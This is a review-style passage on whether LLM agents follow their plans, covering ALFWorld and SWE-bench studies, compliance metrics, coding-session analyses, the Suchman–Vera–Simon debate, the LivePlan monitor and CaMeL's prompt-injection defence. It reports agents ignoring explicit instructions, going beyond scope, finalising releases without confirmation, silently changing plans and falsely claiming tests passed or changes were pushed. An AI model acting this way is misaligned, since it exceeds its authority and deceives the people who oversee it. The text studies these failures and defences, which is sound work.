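| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |

The search executor, which usually tried three or four plans per task, achieved the 92%. To find out how much the extra attempts mattered, Oota and colleagues ran flat ReAct three times and had the same judge pick a run. With this method, DeepSeek-V4 solved 52.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, far below the 91.8% it solved with search. With Qwen3.6, repeating flat ReAct raised success from 53.5% to 66.4%, about halfway to search's 79.6%. With both models, repeated ReAct did slightly better than search on SWE-bench.

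The extra attempts therefore don't explain the whole gain. They also limit where an agent could use the method, because each attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment. An agent buying tickets, for example, can't reset the environment after each purchase.

The hierarchical executor is the better evidence that structure helps, since it reached 84% on ALFWorld in a single attempt. But it generally used more tokens than the simpler executors, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

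The headline comparison also benefits from hindsight, because the 92% comes from the best of four executors, chosen after the results were in. When DeepSeek-V4 had to pick the type of plan itself, routing solved 72.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, still a large improvement on 48.0%. Routing beat the advisory plan in ten of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark, but on WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 did slightly worse with routing (46.0% against 47.2%). Oota and colleagues also found no reliable sign that the models matched plan types to individual tasks better than chance would, given how often they picked each type.

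The predefined executor, which receives a fixed list of steps in order with no re-planning and no second attempt, is the closest comparison for whether enforcing a given plan helps. Compared with the advisory plan, it changed success by between −10 and +8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, depending on the benchmark. Gemma gained much more on ALFWorld (from 15.3% to 51.5%), but it had solved only 11.2% of those tasks with the flat loop, so receiving one small step at a time may have helped with problems unrelated to plan-following.

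On Mind2Web, flat ReAct matched the best purpose-built executor with DeepSeek-V4 and scored only one point lower with Qwen3.6. Adding an advisory plan slightly lowered success for all three models. Erdogan and colleagues had seen a larger drop on web tasks when they added an untrained planner to their executor.

### One plan for every bug

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent that fixes reported bugs. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a smaller coding model.

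SWE-agent has no planner. Its developers wrote a plan into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every run. The plan has four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run that test and write new ones to check the fix.

Because the plan is the same for every bug, this is evidence about how agents treat instructions and only indirectly about the handoff from a planner. But using a fixed plan let Liu and colleagues change one phase, keep everything else the same and see what the agents did.

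They ran eight versions: no plan, the standard plan, the standard plan repeated every five steps, and five variants that each changed the standard plan by omitting reproduction, omitting validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests, adding a summary at the end, or moving reproduction after the patch.

### How to score compliance

Liu and colleagues label each action with its phase and then calculate three scores. Let $\Phi$ be the set of planned phases, $m$ its size, and $S$ the set of phases that appear in the run.

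$$\text{phase compliance} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}$$

$$\text{order compliance} = \frac{L}{m}$$

$$\text{phase fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}$$

Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that the agent performed at least once. Order compliance depends on $L$, the size of the largest group of planned phases whose first appearances are in the right order. Phase fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures.

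Suppose an agent reads the code, edits it, runs the project's existing tests, writes a new test and submits its fix. Its phases are navigation, patch, existing tests and validation.

- The agent performed three of the four planned phases, so phase compliance is 3/4.
- Those three first appeared in the right order, so $L = 3$ and order compliance is also 3/4.
- Running existing tests is outside the plan. The plan and the run together contain five kinds of work, so phase fidelity is 4/5.

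The overall score is $(0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.8)^{1/3} \approx 0.77$. Skipping reproduction counts against the agent twice, because it also lowers the order score. The agent did nothing out of order, but $L$ is divided by all four planned phases.

The labels are much more reliable than Oota and colleagues' order check. Two people labelled 320 actions by hand, and their agreement with each other and with the program was almost perfect (a kappa of 0.99). Recognising an edit is easier than deciding whether an agent has completed a particular step. But the measure is coarse, so an agent that reads the wrong file, edits it badly and writes a useless test can score 1.

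### What agents did when the plan changed

A high score doesn't prove that an agent is following its plan, since it might work the same way without one. The runs without a plan make this easier to judge.

| Model | With the standard plan | With no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | All four phases in order, plus work outside the plan | Mostly the same four phases |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skips reproduction, especially on easier bugs | Similar, often without reproduction |
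| DeepSeek-V3 | Stays within the plan's phases but skips or reorders some | Mostly reads the code and patches it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lowest compliance of the four | Mostly reads the code and patches it |

Devstral-small appears to follow plans more closely than the other models, except when the plan is unusual. When Liu and colleagues moved reproduction after the patch, it usually still reproduced the bug first. On the bugs it fixed, its phase compliance was 0.99 and its order compliance was 0.75, the order score for a run that includes all four phases but swaps one neighbouring pair. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to patching, as the new plan required, but it already tended to do so.

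Removing a phase from the plan gave a less clear result. When the plan omitted bug reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway, but less consistently than with no plan, so the shortened plan had some influence. It is debatable whether reproducing the bug violated the plan, which did not forbid it.

Agents did follow some of the steps added to their plans. When the plan included running existing tests at the start and the end, GPT-5 mini consistently ran them first. Devstral-small ran them only after reading the code. DeepSeek-V3 skipped many of the planned phases and fixed fewer bugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long output of the early tests shifted its focus from the bug to problems with the test environment.

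DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence of whether it follows plans, because in many runs with altered plans it wrote tool calls in the wrong format until the program stopped it. This happened on 349 of 497 bugs when the plan lacked a reproduction step and on 413 when it included a final summary.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs are harder and less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Overall compliance was 13% lower on average. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 often kept reading and patching without reaching validation. The comparison used only 31 bugs, chosen because at least one model could fix them with the standard plan.

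### A language model as the judge

Counting phases works when every task has the same plan. When agents write their own plans, researchers often ask another language model to read the run and judge it. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where GPA stands for goal, plan and action, uses separate judges to score, among other things, whether the agent met the user's goal, whether its plan was good, and whether its actions followed the plan. Separate scores are useful because an agent can follow a bad plan or reach the goal by abandoning a good one.

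Claude Sonnet 4, given a long prompt, judges plan adherence. It finds the plan and any later versions in the record of the run, lists where the agent's actions departed from the version current at the time, and gives a score from 0 to 3. A run gets 3 if the agent completed every step, or if it explained each departure and the cause was unforeseen and outside its control. It gets 0 if the agent skipped or replaced several steps without a meaningful explanation.

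In one example from the prompt, the plan was to find a climate report with a search agent. The agent instead tried to open a file whose name it had made up, without searching first. The judge should mark this as a departure from the plan.

Jia and colleagues tested the judge on 59 runs of a research agent, in which human annotators had marked 65 errors related to plan adherence. The judge caught 89% of them, but only 52% of the problems it flagged matched a marked error. Jia and colleagues argue that its real precision is higher because the annotators missed some errors. The judge's overall score matched a human's on 86% of runs when the two middle scores counted as one.

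Liu and colleagues object that this kind of scoring is expensive and may be unstable. Instability seems manageable for this judge, since five repeated scorings of the same runs agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Cost remains a problem because a model has to read every run in full.

Whether a run counts as following the plan can depend on the measure used. Suppose the traveller's agent has a plan to search for flights, buy the 7 a.m. seat and cancel the hotel night. The seat sells out, so the executor notes this, buys the 1 p.m. seat instead and cancels the night.

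- Liu and colleagues' scores would all be 1 if the phases were searching, buying and cancelling, since all three happened in order.
- Oota and colleagues' program would probably fail the run, because it looks at the target of an action as well as its type, and this was a different flight.
- Jia and colleagues' judge could give full marks, because the executor explained the change and the airline caused it.

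The traveller could not tell from any of these results whether the recorded plan still names the 7 a.m. flight, because a system can score high on adherence and still change the plan without reporting it.

### Why executors depart from plans

Liu and colleagues propose several causes, some of them speculative, and their evidence supports some better than others.

The best-supported explanation for why executors depart from their plans is that they seem to fall back on workflows learned in training. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs before patching them even when the plan put the patch first, and each model behaved similarly with and without a plan.

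The evidence is weaker for the **long context** explanation, that the plan loses influence as the prompt fills up with code, error messages and earlier reasoning. If this is right, repeating the plan should improve compliance. With a reminder every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3's compliance improved, while the others' stayed about the same. The reminders may have kept the agents focused on the bug without making them follow the plan more closely. Oota and colleagues found that long plans break more often, but that isn't clear evidence for the explanation either, because long plans also give an agent more chances to slip.

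**Local choice** means that the model picks each action mainly from what it has just seen. This fits GPT-5 mini's behaviour. It tended to skip reproducing easier bugs, whose reports often already contained enough to locate the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Skipping that step looks more like a sensible shortcut than forgetfulness. DeepSeek-V3's trouble with long test output may be a less helpful example of local choice.

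An executor may also depart from a plan because the plan is wrong. Like ReWOO's planner with the vase, Oota and colleagues' planners had to guess where objects were in ALFWorld. If a step reads "take mug from countertop" and the mug is in a cabinet, the executor has to depart from the plan to finish the task. This probably accounts for some of the broken plans in their results. The advisory executor can at least react to a wrong guess, which is one reason to be cautious about requiring it to follow the plan.

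The drop on SWE-bench Pro could mean that agents had partly memorised how to handle the older benchmark. But the newer bugs are also harder, and an agent stuck on the patch never gets to validation. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### Whether departures do harm

For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that fixed the bug had significantly higher compliance than runs that didn't. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was too small to mean much. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones, though this difference could also be due to chance. If it is real, the model may reserve the full procedure for difficult bugs, which it is less likely to fix.

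These comparisons don't show that departing from the plan causes failure. A run that breaks down early will miss the later phases and also fail to fix the bug, so the same breakdown lowers both plan compliance and the success rate.

Removing the plan is a better test, and it lowered the success rate of all four models. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, probably because they already worked much as the plan prescribed. DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell sharply even though it had followed the plan least. Apparently, a plan can guide an agent usefully even if the agent doesn't carry out every phase. Liu and colleagues also report that an incomplete plan hurt performance more than having no plan, although DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls contributed to this.

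Liu and colleagues found between 4 and 16 bugs per model that the agent solved only without the plan, after excluding bugs with inconsistent results across repeated runs. For one of them, the agent following the standard plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They caution that the model may have remembered the fix from its training data.

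In the study by Oota and colleagues, adherence and success diverge even more on SWE-bench. The hierarchical executor solved more bugs than any other set-up for all three models, yet it completed only 16% of its planned steps with DeepSeek-V4 and 27% with Qwen3.6, the two models for which they report adherence. Some of the uncompleted steps may have been impossible, since one sample plan includes running the project's test suite, which the experiment blocked. An agent can also fix a bug early and leave the rest of a long plan undone.

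Jia and colleagues' data suggest, by contrast, that departures from the plan are often harmful. Annotators rated 52 of the 65 adherence errors in the test runs (80%) as high-impact, compared with 46% of all errors. But the annotators were looking for mistakes, so they would not have recorded departures that did no damage or improved the result.

Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should use compliance as a warning signal rather than try to maximise it. A monitor could remind an agent of its plan only when a departure looks harmful. This is reasonable advice for fixing bugs, because a test can show whether the patch works however the agent arrived at it. It is less satisfactory when a person has approved the plan. If a traveller agreed to the 7 a.m. flight because of a noon meeting, an executor that buys the 1 p.m. seat has failed that traveller even if it stayed within the $400 limit.

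## Re-planning during execution, announced and silent

An executor that leaves its plan is working to a new one, even if the new plan is only a single action long. A supervisor can keep up with such changes only if they reach the record. Suppose again that the 7 a.m. seat sells out and the agent buys the 1 p.m. seat for $385. This could happen in several ways:

- A planner writes a new plan that names the 1 p.m. flight, and the executor follows it, as can happen in Plan-and-Act and LLMCompiler.
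- The executor buys the seat on its own and mentions the change, perhaps in a thought or in its closing message.
- The executor buys the seat and mentions nothing. The recorded plan still names the 7 a.m. flight.

Re-planning is announced if it produces a new recorded plan, and silent if the executor departs from the recorded plan without changing it. An executor can mention the change in either case. If it uses a task-list tool, which some coding agents have, to replace the flight on the list, it has announced the change. If it only mentions the change somewhere in a long log, the recorded plan is still wrong and will mislead anyone who relies on it.

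Announcing a change is also different from asking permission, because an executor may act on the new plan before the traveller can refuse it. Systems that enforce plans need separate rules about who may authorise a new subgoal.

### Following every plan but the first

An agent that re-plans after every step can score perfectly on adherence and still end up far from where it started. Let $P_t$ be the plan in force just before action $a_t$. One natural score for a run of $n$ actions is the share of actions that match the next step of the current plan:

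$$\text{adherence to the current plan} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,a_t = \text{first step of } P_t\,]$$

If the planner rewrites the plan after every action and the executor always carries out the first step, every term in the sum is 1. The formula does not compare $P_n$ with $P_1$.

The flight task could go like this:

| Plan in force | Action and result |
|---|---|
| Check the 7 a.m. seat; buy it; cancel Tuesday's hotel night | Checks the seat, which has sold out |
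| Search for trains on Tuesday evening; buy a ticket; keep the room | Searches and finds a train for $120 |
| Buy the $120 train ticket; keep the room | Buys the ticket |

All three actions match the plan in force, so the score is 1, even though the agent completed only one of the three steps in the first plan. The traveller may be happy to arrive on Tuesday night for $120, or may have had a reason to fly. Nobody could tell from the score that there was a choice to make. Oota and colleagues' sequential executors scored 100% under a similar rule.

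Scoring only against the first plan has the opposite fault, because it penalises an agent for not buying a seat that is no longer available. A reviewer would learn more from both scores and the reason for each revision.

### Plans and actions in 5,851 coding sessions

The adherence studies described so far used benchmark tasks, but *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines ordinary work. It analyses 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, from SWE-chat, a public collection in which developers recorded coding agents working on the developers' own projects. The agent that stated the plan usually also carried it out, so these were not planner–executor pipelines.

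Each session can leave a stated plan, a log of tool calls and a final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, and the surrounding program records the log. Some plans came from task-list tools. For the others, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the steps from phrases such as "I'll" and "let me" in the agent's messages. The researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand and found 33 that the agents had not stated.

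To compare plans with logs, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced every planned step and every tool call to one of six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising work (with task lists or sub-agents) and other. They then calculated

$$\text{Div}(P, L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|},$$

where $P$ is the sequence of planned types, $L$ is the sequence in the log, and LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence. A subsequence keeps the order but may skip items, so extra actions in the log don't count against the agent. Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned type in order and 1 if nothing matches.

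Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit the code, run the tests and update the documentation. It reads two files, makes two edits to the code, runs the tests and stops.

- The plan is read, write, execute, write.
- The log is read, read, write, write, execute.
- The longest common subsequence has three items (read, write, execute), so divergence is $1 - 3/4 = 0.25$.

The agent never updated the documentation, and the score reflects that. But if it had edited the code once more after the tests, the log would end with another write and divergence would fall to 0, because the formula counts code edits and documentation edits alike as writes.

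Only 2,646 sessions had both a log and a plan that the method could recover. Their average divergence was 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. The paper also defines abandonment by action type, so this measure doesn't detect when an agent edits the wrong file either. Abandonment would be zero in the documentation example, because the agent read and wrote, and also ran commands.

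Some features of the method make agents look more faithful than they were. A typical session had about six planned steps and 59 actions, and a log that long will contain many short sequences by chance. Other features, such as the steps that the language model invented, make agents look less faithful than they were.

The figures also don't separate announced from silent re-planning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled all of a session's plans, including later ones, so if an agent openly replaced one plan with another, the discarded steps stayed in the pool and could count as abandoned. Pooling matters because task lists and prose plans often differed. In the 535 sessions with both, their overlap had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match. Task lists tended to follow the user's request, while prose plans covered the next few steps in the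 code.

Divergence had no measurable link to whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as a real absence of a link, but the interval is also compatible with a moderate link in either direction. A measure that ignores which file the agent edited could also hide a link. Later edits are also only one sign of trouble, since changing code cannot correct an unplanned action such as sending an email.

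### What the final reports conveyed

A developer who comes back after an hour may read only the agent's final message. On average, these messages mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions. When another model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the final message alone, it scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

Much of this is because the reports are short. The typical report made four claims about 59 actions, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. Four claims can therefore cover at most 7% of a typical log, however honest and well chosen they are. A claim like "Renamed the function in twelve files" would be matched to only one of the twelve actions. The 9% is good evidence that the report can't replace the log, but it doesn't show that agents left out what mattered.

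Reports were 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, a difference too small to be useful as a warning. This difference appears in the paper's results but not in its abstract.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. For a report $R$, they calculated

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

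The repair index is positive when the sequence of actions in the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log. Across 2,327 sessions the median was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents diverged further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55). Reports tracked the log when agents had followed their plans, but usually looked more like the plan when agents had departed furthest from it.

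This would be troubling for oversight, because a report would be least reliable about the changes a reader most needs to know about. However, part of the correlation comes from the formula. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole planned sequence, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The index then can't be positive. More generally, at most $|P| - \text{LCS}(P,L)$ of the items that the report shares with the plan can be missing from the log's match with the plan, which gives

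$$\text{Rep} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|}\,\text{Div}(P,L).$$

The highest possible value of the index therefore rises with divergence, even if agents write their reports without regard to their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, and the relationship barely changed, but controlling for length doesn't remove this limit. Positive values are possible under the limit but not inevitable, so the positive scores at high divergence are still some evidence that reports lean towards the plan. A comparison with reports shuffled between similar sessions would show how much of the effect is real.

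A few reports were plainly wrong. One stated that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command.

It is unclear how common such claims are, because the researchers' automatic check failed validation. They compared a model's verdicts with hand coding on 99 claims. The model found support in the log for 67% of them, and the human coder for 36%. Agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.19). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. The hand-coded share isn't a usable estimate of the overall rate either, because the sample was deliberately drawn to include claims from each category of verdict.

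The sessions come from one kind of work and mostly one tool, since Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of them. How often an AI travel agent or office assistant changes its plan is still unknown. The researchers looked for data from other fields, but one dataset they examined recorded clicks and screen positions without any of the agent's own text, so it had no stated plans or reports to compare.

### Departures that developers noticed

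Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem through developers' complaints in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Across 20,574 sessions, they counted a failure only when the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent. The two studies are not independent, because 5,785 of these sessions also come from SWE-chat.

A language model picked out candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. An episode could fall into more than one category.

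The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit instruction. Some agents marked tasks as done after the developer had told them to wait for approval. One turned a small database change into a full migration. In 10% of episodes, the agent went beyond the scope of the request, for example by editing code when the developer had only asked a question.

Agents reported their progress inaccurately in 23% of episodes. Typically, the agent said a feature worked or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was untrue. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent also violated an instruction. Tang and colleagues describe agents reporting that they had met a developer's condition when the evidence showed otherwise. This is close to silent re-planning, except that the requirement came from the developer rather than a planner.

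These percentages are shares of complaints, not rates per session. Complaints per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violated instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of complaints. The increase for inaccurate reports was not statistically significant within either command-line or code-editor sessions, so the changing mix of the two may explain part of it.

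In about 90% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly when an agent went past an explicit limit, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation. But among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in only 3% and after the developer objected in 91%. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers' objections will keep limiting the damage as people leave agents to work alone for longer.

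The method misses departures that nobody noticed, which are the kind silent re-planning is most likely to produce. Comparing plans with logs can reveal these departures, but not whether anyone would have minded them. Together, the studies suggest that developers care less about an agent departing from its own plan than about it ignoring what they asked for, though neither study tested this directly.

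### Whether plans control action

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich present their results as a test of an older argument about what plans are for. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins that argument with two ways of crossing the sea. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets out with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars as they change. The Trukese navigator can always point to the destination but can't describe the course.

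Suchman claims that all action, even planned action, resembles Trukese navigation, in which the navigator sets out with an objective and responds to conditions as they arise. People use plans to think about what to do beforehand and to explain it afterwards, but a plan can't settle the details, which depend on circumstances. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can be simplified because the traveller can also look at the terrain. A plan's vagueness is useful for the same reason. Once an action is over, people can describe almost any course it took as if it had followed a plan.

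The evidence came from people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, which had a plan for each job and tracked users' progress by the few changes it could detect. One display told users to place all their originals in the document handler, but two users with a three-page document put in only the first page because they meant to copy one page at a time. The system detected a document in the handler and treated the step as complete. Later the users swapped page one for page two while the system was still waiting for them to remove the original, which left the users and the system each waiting for the other. The six action types have much the same weakness as the copier's sensors, because any edit can pass for the planned one.

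In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the view that people think by manipulating symbols, including symbols that represent plans. They replied to an example from Suchman's 1987 book, in which a canoeist plans a route through rapids but abandons the plan and relies on skill once in the water. They found this implausible because someone who couldn't roughly keep to a planned route would be foolish to attempt the rapids.

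Vera and Simon's main objection is that Suchman had the wrong idea of a plan. They see a plan as a strategy for choosing each action based on current information, not a fixed sequence of steps. A good plan for the rapids includes ways to recover when the canoe goes off course. They add that planning matters most when mistakes are hard to undo.

Vera and Simon may have overstated their disagreement with Suchman. They attribute to her the view that plans have no causal relation to actions, but admit in a footnote that the same page of her book is less absolute. Suchman (1995) complained of a common misreading and accepted that general formulations exist, are useful and have consequences. In the book's second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she still maintained that instructions and plans depend on forms of action that they can't fully specify.

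The session data can settle very little of this. Agents often departed from their stated plans, and the departures had no clear connection with later corrections, which fits Suchman's description. But the divergence formula treats a plan as a fixed list, an idea Vera and Simon reject. Suppose an agent's strategy is to run the tests and look for the bug only if one fails. If every test passes and the agent stops, it has followed its strategy. The formula would still count a divergence if the list included "look for the bug".

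Logs alone can't show whether plans influence action, because that is a causal question. An experimenter has to change the plan and watch what the agent does, as in the SWE-agent experiments, where agents acted on some changes and ignored others. Even then, the result would be about language models, whereas Suchman, Vera and Simon were arguing about people.

Their exchange is more useful as advice on writing plans. "Buy the 7 a.m. seat" gives the executor no guidance when the seat sells out. "Buy the 7 a.m. seat; if it has gone, buy any seat under $400 that arrives before noon; otherwise ask" covers the foreseeable problems. An executor that buys another morning flight is then following the plan, and one that buys the 1 p.m. seat has clearly broken it. No list of conditions will cover everything, as Suchman would point out, but under the last clause the executor asks when none of them applies.

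### Steering an agent while it runs

Another response to drift is to correct the agent before it strays far. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) built LivePlan for SWE-agent, the bug-fixing agent with a fixed plan in its prompt. Ordinary program code monitors the run, and a separate language model gives advice when the code detects a problem.

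The monitor checks each action the agent proposes before it runs. It keeps a graph of the agent's actions and a list of the phases the agent has gone through. It looks for ten warning signs, which fall into two groups.

LivePlan rejects an action when it detects certain signs, such as the agent editing code before finding the bug, submitting without testing the fix, or repeating steps without progress. It then adds advice to the agent's history, and the agent tries again. After five rejections in a row, LivePlan allows the next action regardless.

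Other signs, such as spending more than seven steps in one phase, may only mean that the bug is difficult. In these cases the action goes ahead, but the agent receives advice for the steps that follow. The advice is a stock message if the adviser has already given advice within the last five steps. Otherwise the adviser reads the bug report and the recent actions and recommends a next step.

Liu and Dehghan's team separated the monitor from the adviser because a model asked to both find problems and suggest fixes may find problems that aren't there. They compared LivePlan with an adviser that intervened every five steps and with SAGE, an earlier system that studies a finished run, writes a new plan and starts again. All three used the same advisers, which were stronger than the models they advised. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed in the Python part of SWE-bench Pro.

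| Model running the agent | No adviser | SAGE | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.2 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

LivePlan also raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 5 to 11 percentage points. Across both benchmarks, it added about ten points on average and cost about $0.08 more per bug.

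Some of the gain over the unaided agent comes from a stronger model's help. The comparison with regular advice better isolates the monitor's effect, and LivePlan led regular advice by 2 to 5 points. To reduce the role of luck, the team repeated the analysis on bugs where two unaided runs had given the same result. LivePlan still came first, but its gains over the unaided agent shrank to between 3 and 10 points, and with Gemini its lead over regular advice was only half a point.

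LivePlan also improved adherence, by the same compliance measures as in the earlier SWE-agent study. Agents completed more of the planned phases and kept them in order more often. This is partly to be expected, since the monitor blocks agents for skipping phases. The share of finished runs with at least one blocking sign fell from 56% to 34% on SWE-bench Pro and from 40% to 14% on Verified. Agents sometimes did more work outside the plan, which the team attributes to useful suggestions from the adviser, such as extra tests.

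LivePlan still depends heavily on the executor. In nearly all the cases where it failed on a bug that the unaided agent had fixed, the advice was right but the executor didn't carry it out properly. In one run, the adviser named all five elements of the correct fix. The executor, MiniMax-M2.5, made some of the changes, later decided one was wrong, reversed it and submitted an incomplete patch.

SAGE had the opposite problem. One of its plans told the agent to write code in a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch. It had fixed the same bug without the new plan. Liu and colleagues found that weaker executors often followed such mistaken instructions faithfully. An executor that always obeys will repeat its adviser's mistakes, but if it uses its own judgement, it will sometimes reject good advice.

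LivePlan does a kind of re-planning by adding advice to the agent's history, without ever waiting for a person. The plan in the prompt stays the same, so a developer has to read the history to see when the run changed course.

The monitor detects phases of work and repeated actions, but it doesn't check whether a particular choice matches the plan. A version for the flight task could block a purchase made before any search, but it would allow the 1 p.m. ticket in place of the 7 a.m. one, because both purchases come after a search. To prevent that, a program would have to compare the flight number in the purchase call with the one in the plan and refuse the call until they match.

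## Systems that bind the executor to the plan

An executor can ignore a plan given in its prompt, so only program code can force it to follow the plan. The simplest method is to control which tools the executor has at each step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of a plan to calculate a total cost and then email it. During the first step, the executor has a calculator but cannot send email. On the flight task, an executor restricted this way would have no purchase tool while it compared fares, so it could not buy early however it interpreted its prompt. By contrast, the purpose-built executors that Oota and colleagues tested could treat each step as a hint.

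The method is crude, since the purchase tool would still accept any flight number. Del Rosario and colleagues also argue that an agent locks in the order of its actions by writing its whole plan before reading outside data, but this is true only if code enforces the plan. They allow the executor to be a ReAct agent, which can call any of its tools any number of times within a single step.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

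Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the choice of steps away from the executor altogether. It is a defence against prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions and the agent that reads it obeys them. CaMeL builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to keep the model that plans apart from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

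1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the untrusted text that tools return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables.
3. When the plan needs a fact from free text, the interpreter sends the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the form that the plan asked for, such as an email address.
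4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies rules that allow or deny the call according to these labels.

The planning model might write this program for the flight task. `query_ai_assistant` calls the second model, and the other tool names are made up.

```
notice  = read_message("cancellation notice")
booking = read_booking("hotel")
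trip    = query_ai_assistant(f"Route and date in {notice}", Trip)
flights = search_flights(trip.route, trip.date)
cheap   = [f for f in flights if f.price <= 400]
if cheap:
    pick = query_ai_assistant(f"Best of {cheap}, given {booking}?", Flight)
    buy_ticket(pick.number)
    if booking.refundable:
        cancel_night(booking.id)
else:
    notify_user("No seat costs $400 or less.")
```

With the fares from the earlier example, `cheap` contains the two Wednesday flights. The second model picks one and the interpreter buys it. Refunds ended at noon, so the interpreter skips the room cancellation, which the ReWOO plan would have carried out regardless. If the airline's notice also contained an instruction to buy an upgrade, that instruction might corrupt the value of `trip`, but the interpreter would not buy an upgrade because no line of the program buys one.

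### Control-flow integrity

In computer security, control-flow integrity means that a running program can follow only the paths that a predefined policy permits. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents. It defines a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the results of earlier calls. An agent has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

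Let $u$ be the user's request, $d$ the trusted descriptions and $r_i$ the result of the $i$-th tool call. The definitions then amount to

$$P = \text{Planner}(u, d), \qquad \text{tool}_{k+1} = P(r_1, \dots, r_k).$$

The results $r_1, \dots, r_k$ can select a path through the plan $P$, but they can't change it. In a ReAct loop, by contrast, a tool's output can lead to any action the agent can take.

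By this definition, the original ReWOO also has control-flow integrity, provided that none of its tools is an agent, because its planner finishes before any tool returns a result. Shrestha and colleagues' adapted version loses it because its planner can write a new plan after reading the tools' results. Plan-and-Act also lacks it because its planner reads every new page.

The definition restricts where the paths come from but not how many there are. A plan that asks the second model which tool to use next, and has a branch for every tool, would satisfy the definition, yet untrusted text could still determine every action. Control-flow integrity therefore protects the user only to the extent that the plan is narrow, and narrow plans are hard to write for some tasks.

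### What fixed plans cost

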